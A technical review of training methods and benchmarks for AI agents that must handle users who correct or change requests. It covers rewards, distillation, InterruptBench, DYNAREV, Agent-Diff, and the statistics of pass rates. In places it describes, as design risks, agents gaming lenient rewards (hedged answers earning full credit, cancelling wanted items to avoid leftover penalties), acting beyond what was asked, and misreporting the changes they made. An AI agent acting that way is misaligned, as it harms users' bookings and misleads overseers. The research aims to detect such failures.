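R = Rᵥ + αRₛ

Rᵥ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rₛ is the *anchor*. The original model reads the full request and assigns a probability to each successive piece of the reply. Rₛ is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so replies aren't penalised for being long. For a reply of three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, Rₛ is the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6.

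The researchers set α to 1 divided by the number of replies in the group, so a wrong answer can never outscore a right one by sounding more like the original model. With eight replies, the anchor in this example adds 0.075, making the reward 1.075 for a right answer and 0.075 for a wrong one.

They tested the method on arithmetic in two settings. In one, the user adds the details of a problem one at a time. In the other, the user gives the whole problem with some wrong values and then corrects them. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

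| Model | Added: before | Added: correctness reward | Added: with anchor | Corrected: before | Corrected: correctness reward | Corrected: with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

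With the anchor added to the correctness reward, accuracy rose by 13 to 22 points when the user added details and by 5 to 15 points when the user corrected them. The anchor contributed 4 to 8 points of the gain when the user added details but at most 2 points when the user corrected them, and it lowered the result for Qwen2.5-7B.

An ordinary correctness reward also worked for Tack and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B for fewer than 50 steps on arithmetic conversations with changing requests, rewarding only the last answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 76%, and the model did as well as before on problems given in a single message.

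The anchor may be more useful where no program can check the answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the anchor alone worked about as well as combining it with the correctness reward. But the designer still needs an accurate statement of the final request, and nobody has written one for most real conversations.

Training a model to copy right answers was less reliable. It improved all four models when the user added details, but made three of them worse at handling corrections. Another common method, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, lowered accuracy on corrections for all four. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 58.5% to 36.8% on corrections but rose from 47.0% to 55.9% on added details, so testing only added details would have made the training look successful.

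### Training on accepted and rejected changes

Chen, Chen and colleagues also used their matched sets for training. In one problem, a chef buys four bags of onions for a total of $300. The conversation then takes one of four courses:

- The user carries on giving the details.
- The user asks two questions about the number of bags.
- The user suggests two bags and then accepts the change, making the answer $150.
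- The user suggests two bags and then rejects the change, leaving the answer at $300.

A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and is given a complete statement of the active request. The student is given the whole conversation and generates an answer. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of that answer closer to the teacher's. All four versions count equally. Training includes a problem only if the teacher can solve it with both the old and the new value.

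The next table gives average accuracy across four models and four kinds of task. For comparison, the researchers also trained the models to copy the teacher's correct answers.

| Training | No interruption | Questions only | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 42.7 | 41.0 | 31.5 |
| Copying right answers | 55.6 | 51.8 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 59.4 | 55.6 | 50.9 | 38.6 |

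Both methods helped on average, but not in every case. After learning from the teacher's probabilities, Qwen3-8B solved 66 of 103 arithmetic problems when the user accepted the change, up from 56. When the user rejected it, the model solved 24, down from 39. The model may have learned to accept every suggestion, which would explain both changes, but its wrong answers could have other causes.

On tool calls, training the same model to copy right answers had the opposite effect. It got 60 of 104 right after a rejected change, up from 41, but only 33 after an accepted one, down from 48. Balanced training data evidently doesn't guarantee balanced behaviour, so designers should check the results for accepted and rejected changes separately.

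These matched sets also have no version in which the user wants both values, as in "two more bags", so they can't show whether a model has learned to tell a replacement from an addition.

### Training a tracker or the model's reasoning

Another option is to train only the part of the system that keeps the request up to date. Zhang and colleagues did this for StateForge, training a 2-billion-parameter tracker and leaving the 122-billion-parameter agent that solves the tasks unchanged. In their method, *on-policy distillation*, the small model produces its own output and learns from a teacher's assessment of it. This suits tracking because one mistake can lead to others. If the tracker leaves Tuesday in the list, it has to update that incorrect list after the next message. It would never encounter this situation in training if it saw only perfect examples.

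One round of training clearly improved the small tracker, raising its score from 0.266 to 0.445. The paper compares this with the full-sized tracker's 0.428, but the two scores aren't reliably comparable because, according to the appendix, the training scores come from a different evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to update the request in its own reasoning, without a separate tracker. The model learned from a teacher's examples that spelled out each update. Its score on conversations where the request changes rose from 0.296 to 0.461. On requests given in a single message, its score fell from 0.745 to 0.718, a drop small enough to be chance. A designer should still check for this drop, since many users never change their request.

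Even after training, the model did much worse when the request changed than when it didn't. The training examples need to cover the answer as well as the list of requirements, since a model can keep an accurate list without following it in its answer.

### Changing tool calls before they run

In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained voice agents to begin work while the user is still speaking and revise their plans as they hear more. An agent can replace a planned tool call by issuing another with the same number, or remove it with a special command. Calls that only look something up can run immediately, but calls that change something wait until the user has finished speaking and the agent has stopped editing its plan.

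To create examples of corrections, the researchers split each request into short segments and asked a larger model which tools it would call after each one. Some calls turned out to be wrong once the rest of the request arrived. The researchers kept these mistakes and had the larger model write the reasoning for the mistaken call and then for its correction. About 10% of the training examples included one of these mistakes.

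On simulated tasks for a laptop assistant, the trained Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 62.1% of the time and took 2.5 seconds to respond. A conventional version that waited for the whole request succeeded 65.6% of the time but took 4.1 seconds. When the researchers put the conventional version into the new system without further training, it succeeded 14.3% of the time. The gap between 14.3% and 62.1% doesn't show how much the correction examples helped, because the model also had to learn to work with half-finished requests.

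These traces train an agent to withdraw a pending action. For example, if a user says "Tuesday, no, Thursday" in one breath, the agent never makes the Tuesday booking. The traces don't cover corrections that come after the agent has reported the booking, when it would have to cancel a real restaurant reservation.

Zhu and colleagues trained an agent on longer conversations, deducting 0.5 from its reward whenever it went back to a value the user had replaced and 0.8 when it used a value that appeared nowhere in the user's messages or the tool results. Its average score across nine measures rose from 61.2 to 64.0. Their version of the anchor method reached 62.0, so that method's large gains on arithmetic may not carry over to tool use. Both figures are weak evidence about corrections, because only 258 of the 5,639 longer training conversations contained a task change of this kind.

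### Training a model to update its notes

Patel, who measured how often assistants lose updated facts from their notes, also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep them, using 2,000 generated histories. In one history, the user settles in Chicago, moves to Atlanta three sessions later, and then talks about a desk, the weather and a recipe. After the last session, the model must use its notes to answer where the user lives. It earns a reward if its answer contains the current value, in this case Atlanta.

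The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97 during training. Learning then stopped, because GRPO compares replies within a group and nearly all of them were now right. The trained model still answered only 13 of the 78 questions from the earlier test correctly, up from 7 before training. The gain is small and comes from a single training run, so it could be chance.

The reward was also lenient. Patel designed a penalty for giving an old value but didn't use it in this run, so the answer "Chicago or Atlanta" would have earned full marks.

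### What can go wrong

A model trained only on replacements may learn to overwrite everything, but this is an inference. None of these studies tested it directly by training one model on replacements alone and another on a matched set. Some existing data would allow the habit to form. In both of Patel's published examples, a model could earn the reward by always reporting the latest value. Qwen3-8B's poor results after rejected changes are the closest thing to a measurement, but that model had trained on a balanced set.

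Generated corrections can also sound too much alike. When Steindl and colleagues tried several models for writing repairs, some showed habits such as starting every message with "Ah, i see!" A model trained on messages like these might learn to recognise the opening words and miss a correction that is just "Thursday". Zhang and colleagues found that 96 of 100 simulated messages expressed the intended change, but a simulator could pass that check while using the same phrase every time.

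Hooper and colleagues measured a large drop in task completion on real speech. They tested their models on 177 requests, recorded by 24 people, that contained hesitations, transcription errors and some changes of mind. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model and training | Simulated tasks | Real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, conventional | 65.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained to revise early calls | 62.1 | 13.6 |
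| Llama-3.2-3B, conventional | 66.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained to revise early calls | 65.2 | 15.3 |

The models trained to revise their calls did worse than the conventional ones and were slower, because they sometimes repeated actions. The wording of the corrections can't explain the whole drop, since many requests contained other difficulties. The answer key may also have contributed, because its rules required the correct plan to include the user's initial tool calls even after a change of mind. This could count against an agent that rightly never carried them out. The results still show that success on generated requests poorly predicts how a model will handle real ones.

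The third danger, that a reward based on the final answer will not reflect leftover effects of the earlier request, is also an inference. Tack and colleagues and Patel reward only the model's final answer. That is enough for arithmetic or a question about someone's address. But an agent trained in the same way to make bookings could receive the full reward for answering "Your table is on Thursday" while Tuesday's table was still reserved. Zhu and colleagues reward the tool calls, but a language model generates most of the results, so there is no working booking system in which an uncancelled reservation could show up.

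A designer can base the reward on the world state instead. Hooper and colleagues score their agents by carrying out the correct actions in one copy of a simulated laptop and comparing it with the copy the agent used. The same comparison could supply a reward during training. It should count missing items as well as leftover ones, because an agent that is penalized only for leftovers could learn to cancel Priya's cookbook along with the Tuesday table.

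## Testing whether corrections are carried out

A test of corrections has to check the state of the environment as well as the agent's reply. Several benchmarks change the request while an agent is working, but most leave out the hardest case, in which the agent has to notice for itself that something it has already done is now wrong. StreamBench includes this case but uses a language model to judge the outcome.

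### Interrupting an agent partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which has 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each task has three versions. In one, the user's opening request leaves out a detail, and a later message adds it. In another, the request gets a detail wrong, and a later message replaces it. In the third, the request includes an extra detail, and a later message withdraws it.

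To decide when to interrupt the agent, the researchers let it finish the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the new message and let the agent continue. They also graded the uninterrupted run against the final request, to see how often an agent passes without receiving the new message. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks Claude Opus 4.5 passed.

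| Kind of change | Without the new message | With the new message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 | 91 |
| Replacement | 4 | 89 |
| Withdrawal | 50 | 85 |

Claude passed 54% of the tasks when it received the replacement and 2% when it didn't. The other five models passed between 29 and 68 tasks with the replacement and at most 8 without it. Success on these tasks therefore depends almost entirely on using the new value.

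The withdrawals are a weaker test because Claude passed 50 of those tasks without learning that the user had dropped a requirement. Zou and colleagues meant every message to be necessary and reviewed each one by hand, but the withdrawal message evidently made no difference in those runs. Rerunning each task without the correction is an easy way to find such cases and remove them.

The 54% also doesn't measure how much changing the request hurt Claude's performance. The researchers didn't report how often Claude passes when it has the final request from the start, so it might have failed many of the other 76 tasks anyway.

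The main limit is that the interruptions are designed never to invalidate work the agent has already done, so an agent may have to edit a search form but never has to cancel a purchase. Some agents still fail to replace old values. In one failed run, a user asks the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then says that the trip starts from Randyland. The agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route.

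Zou and colleagues also varied the timing of the message. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. They conclude that late messages help strong models and hurt weaker ones. However, their figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error, so the claim about weaker models needs checking.

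### Reacting to a change and satisfying it

Interrupting every agent 60% of the way through its task can catch one while it is still searching and another when it is about to pay. DYNAREV, the benchmark that showed the benefit of rewriting the instructions after a change, instead introduces the change when the agent reaches a set stage, such as seeing the results of its first flight search. In a sample of tasks, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that the first change arrived 57% of the way through on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points, so a fixed position would often have missed the intended stage.

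The benchmark has 181 tasks. In 76, the user only adds requirements; in 62, the user replaces one; and in 43, the replacement is conditional. For example, the user may accept an overnight flight only if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The next table shows results for five models. A response counts as prompt if the agent acted in line with the change within its next three actions.

| Model | Requirements met | Tasks fully completed | Prompt responses | Average steps |
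|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% | 50.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% | 24.9 |

The models responded promptly to changes at almost the same rate, but GPT-6.1 Sol fully completed far fewer tasks than DeepSeek or Gemini. A prompt response was a poor predictor of how well a model carried out the change. When Claude Opus 5.5 responded promptly to a change, its final result met 67.7% of the requirements in that change, compared with 62.8% when it didn't. The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol were 58.7% and 46.5%. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose the more expensive one.

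These results don't establish whether replacements are harder than additions. On the simpler of the two sets of tasks, all five models met a smaller share of the requirements when the user replaced something than when the user added something, but on the harder set all five met a larger share. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from 85.8% with additions to 69.7% with replacements on the simpler set, and from 48.0% to 56.8% on the harder one. These differences may come from the tasks themselves, because the replacement tasks aren't the addition tasks with one message changed. A fair comparison needs conversations that are the same except for that message.

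Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared changing requests with requests given in a single message, but only on 30 tasks where the change was an addition. There is no such comparison for replacements. Across the five models, the agent did better with the changing request in 48 comparisons, worse in 42 and equally well in 60.

DYNAREV also leaves out some important corrections. Users can replace preferences such as colour or price range, but never the destination of a trip or the kind of product they want, so no user says "No, I meant Milan." A language model grades each run from the agent's answer and the pages it visited. Nothing checks whether the agent left an unwanted item in a basket or made a booking twice.

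### How long an agent takes to recover

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly agents adapt when a customer's goal changes. The benchmark has 315 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. It counts the turns from the change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

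Separating the three is useful because an agent can agree to a change quickly but take longer to act on it. But the headline recovery rate uses only the first. An agent counts as recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person, even if it never achieves the goal. On a new set of airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, yet Claude had the higher overall task score, 69.9% to 59.5%. Both models are now old, but a recovery rate defined this way would be just as misleading for a new one.

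Many of the changes are just the customer's next task. In one case, a bank customer asks the agent to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a charge. The agent should leave the card unlocked. Such cases are good tests of whether an agent undoes too much, but they don't show whether it can undo earlier work.

The benchmark's measure of duplicate tool calls reached 89% for GPT-4o on the new retail tasks. Much of this came from repeating the same lookup, which wastes time but does no lasting damage. A test of corrections should count duplicate bookings instead.

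### When the user asks for the clean-up

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work from images. It has 258 conversations and 511 tools, and in some conversations the user changes the goal or corrects an earlier mistake. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, passed 48.8% of the conversations.

The simulated user's changes are easier to handle than a real user's. It is instructed to check whether the agent has already acted on the old request and, if so, to ask for those actions to be undone before making the new request. An agent can therefore pass by doing only what it is asked. A real user who says "No, I meant Thursday" is unlikely to add "and please cancel the Tuesday table", so the benchmark doesn't test what matters most to that user, which is whether the agent cancels the old booking without being asked.

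Conversations with a change of goal had the highest success rate of any kind. Ma and colleagues explain that the pass criteria cover only what should happen after the change, which makes the task shorter. The high success rate therefore may not mean that agents are especially good at changing course.

Partial credit is risky in this kind of test because a nearly correct result can still be useless, such as a booking with the right restaurant, hour and party size but the wrong evening. Ma and colleagues scored how close the final data came to the right answer, and separately judged whether the agent had done everything correctly. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for closeness, GPT-5.4 failed the stricter test 52% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 48%. In the failed runs, the agents had often misread a detail, missed an instruction or done something nobody asked for.

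*DeskCraft* (2026) tests agents on 538 tasks in professional software for design, video, audio and 3D work. Users can send a message while the agent is working or after it has finished its turn, so they can correct a request late. GPT-5.4 completed 31.6% of the standard tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones. The interactive tasks also involve clarifications, feedback and extra instructions, so the four-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of corrections.

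A test of corrections works better with tasks that the agent can already do. If an agent fails most tasks, it is hard to tell which failures a correction caused. Yuan, Zhou and Xiong (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in their test of long computer tasks, completed only 20.6% of them. Agents missed information that arrived partway through, but they also lost track of requirements and skipped checks.

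### Comparing the world before and after

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) offers a good way to check what an agent has changed. It uses copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and starts every run from the same data. A program takes a snapshot of the data before and after the agent works, then lists everything the agent added, deleted or edited. The agent can take any route to the right result.

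Each task has rules for what the list of changes should contain. A rule specifies the kind of change, the kind of item, the values the item must have and how many items should match. For example, an agent that added two events would fail the rule "one event added, on Thursday at eight". If the list contains a change that no rule covers, the agent scores zero on the task. An agent that satisfies eight rules out of ten but deletes an unrelated file therefore gets no credit. The designers can exempt harmless fields, such as the time of the last edit.

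None of the 224 tasks is designed around a correction, so the method needs adjusting. One agent may move the Tuesday booking to Thursday, while another cancels it and makes a new one. A rule that requires an edited booking would fail the second agent, although the user gets the same table. The designer can avoid this by comparing the active bookings at the end with those from before the user's original request. In both cases, the only difference is one new booking for Thursday.

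It also helps to take a snapshot just before the correction. If the agent hadn't yet booked Tuesday, it had nothing to undo, and the run shouldn't count as a successful undo.

Snapshots can still miss a risky sequence of actions. If an agent cancels a Tuesday reservation before looking for a table on Thursday, the final state looks correct as long as Thursday is free. The test should include cases where Thursday is full. In those cases, the agent should keep the Tuesday reservation and ask the user what to do.

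### Building a test

A designer can combine the useful parts of these benchmarks in a test of their own:

1. *Choose jobs the agent can do.* Give the agent each final request in a single message, and keep the jobs it nearly always completes. Use the same jobs for every agent in a comparison.
2. *Write matched messages.* For each job, write a replacement, an addition and a withdrawal that follow exactly the same conversation. Vary the wording so that the agent can't rely on a phrase such as "I need to correct that".
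3. *Send each message at two points.* In one version, the message arrives before the agent has booked anything. In the other, the agent has already made the booking and sent the email. Loading both into the simulated services beforehand gives every agent the same actions to undo.
4. *Don't let the simulated user help.* The user sends the correction once, without restating the final request or asking for a clean-up. The user can answer questions and approve a cancellation fee up to a set limit.
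5. *Take three snapshots.* Record the data before the original request, just before the correction and at the end.
6. *Remove the correction and run the case again.* If the agent still passes, the case can't show whether it handled the correction.

The fourth step matters because a helpful user can hide a failure, as happened in IntentFlux when the user restated the final request. Simulated users also make mistakes. A person who read 100 conversations from MM-ToolSandBox found that the simulated user had misbehaved in 10, of which the automated judge had caught only 4. It is safer to write the exact wording of the correction in advance and let a model improvise only the answers to the agent's questions.

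The next table shows how to score three matched messages when the agent has already booked Tuesday and emailed Priya.

| Check | "No, I meant Thursday" | "Same again on Thursday, please" | "Actually, call the dinner off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value present | A table on Thursday | A table on Thursday | Doesn't apply |
| Old value gone | No table on Tuesday | Doesn't apply | No table on Tuesday |
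| Everything else unchanged | Still six people at eight; other bookings intact | Tuesday's table also stands | Other bookings intact |
| No duplicates | One table and one new email | One table each day and one new email | One new email |

The agent passes a case only if it passes every check that applies. Recording the checks separately is still useful because they point to different faults. If the Tuesday table is still booked, the agent has failed to undo an earlier action. If the party size is missing, it has discarded too much. Two tables on Thursday may mean that the booking site was slow and the agent submitted the form twice.

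The "old value gone" check applies to live bookings, calendar entries and reminders. It can't apply to the email Priya already has, and the new email to her may rightly mention Tuesday. A person or a model has to read the new email to check that it makes the day clear. They also have to read the agent's final reply, which may describe the changes wrongly even when the bookings are right.

To make the third check harder to pass by accident, the designer can add details that a careless agent would lose, such as a high chair the user requested by phone.

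### Why replacements alone aren't enough

Suppose a designer has 100 replacement cases and 100 matched addition cases. One agent always overwrites the old booking, while another always keeps it and makes a new one. Both ignore whether the user wants a replacement or an addition. The table shows how many of the 200 cases each agent would pass as the designer adds more checks.

| Checks | Always overwrites | Always adds |
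|---|---|---|
| New value present | 200 | 200 |
| New value present, old value gone | 200 | 100 |
| The above, and everything else unchanged | 100 | 100 |
| All four | 100 | 100 |

Both agents pass the first check, because there is always a table on Thursday. The agent that always adds a booking fails the second check. The agent that always overwrites passes the second but fails the third, because it cancelled Tuesday's table when the user wanted both.

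The agent that always overwrites the earlier request passes every replacement case, even with all four checks. On a test with 180 replacements and 20 additions, it would score 90% despite failing every addition, and a designer might think it was a very good agent. Each kind of change should therefore have its own score, whatever the mix of cases.

The average can also mislead for less extreme agents. An agent that passes 98 replacements and 62 additions has the same average as one that passes 80 of each, but the first will cancel something the user wanted in more than a third of additions. A simple extra measure is the number of matched pairs in which the agent gets both versions right, on which an agent that always overwrites scores zero.

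Withdrawals also need a separate score. When a user says "Actually, call the dinner off", there are no new details to replace the old ones, so an agent that treats every correction as a replacement may ask for another day instead of cancelling the dinner.

### How sure the result is

An agent that passes 100 cases out of 100 could still fail sometimes. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well. A good choice for pass rates is the *Wilson interval*:

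(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the proportion of cases the agent passed, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows this interval for the agents above.

| Agent | Replacements passed | 95% interval | Additions passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always overwrites | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% | 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% |
| Often overwrites | 98 of 100 | 93% to 99% | 62 of 100 | 52% to 71% |
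| Equally good at both | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

An agent that passes all 100 test cases could still fail on almost four in every 100 corrections. That may be fine for an agent that only shows search results, but one that books flights could make dozens of duplicate or unwanted bookings for every 1,000 corrections. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%, the agent would have to pass about 380 cases without a failure.

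Small differences between published scores may also be due to chance. On DYNAREV, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fully completed 43.1% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 42.5%, a difference of one task out of 181. Each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

When two agents take the same test, comparing their results case by case is better than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one agent passes 80 of 100 replacement cases and the other passes 90. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 71% to 87% and 83% to 94%. But suppose the higher-scoring agent alone passed 14 cases and the other alone passed 4. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

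Running each case three times shows whether an agent is consistent, but three runs of 100 cases shouldn't be counted as 300 separate cases. Pysklo and colleagues therefore average the runs for each task and then use a *Bayesian bootstrap*. A program gives every task a random weight, calculates the overall score, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those scores forms the interval. Unlike the Wilson formula, this method also works when tasks have partial scores.

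However, the bootstrap fails when an agent passes every task, because the score is 100% whatever the weights and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval is safer in that case. Neither method helps if the test cases are too alike. A hundred corrections that all move a dinner to another day show how well an agent changes days, but give little evidence of what it will do when the user corrects the party size or says they meant a different Priya.
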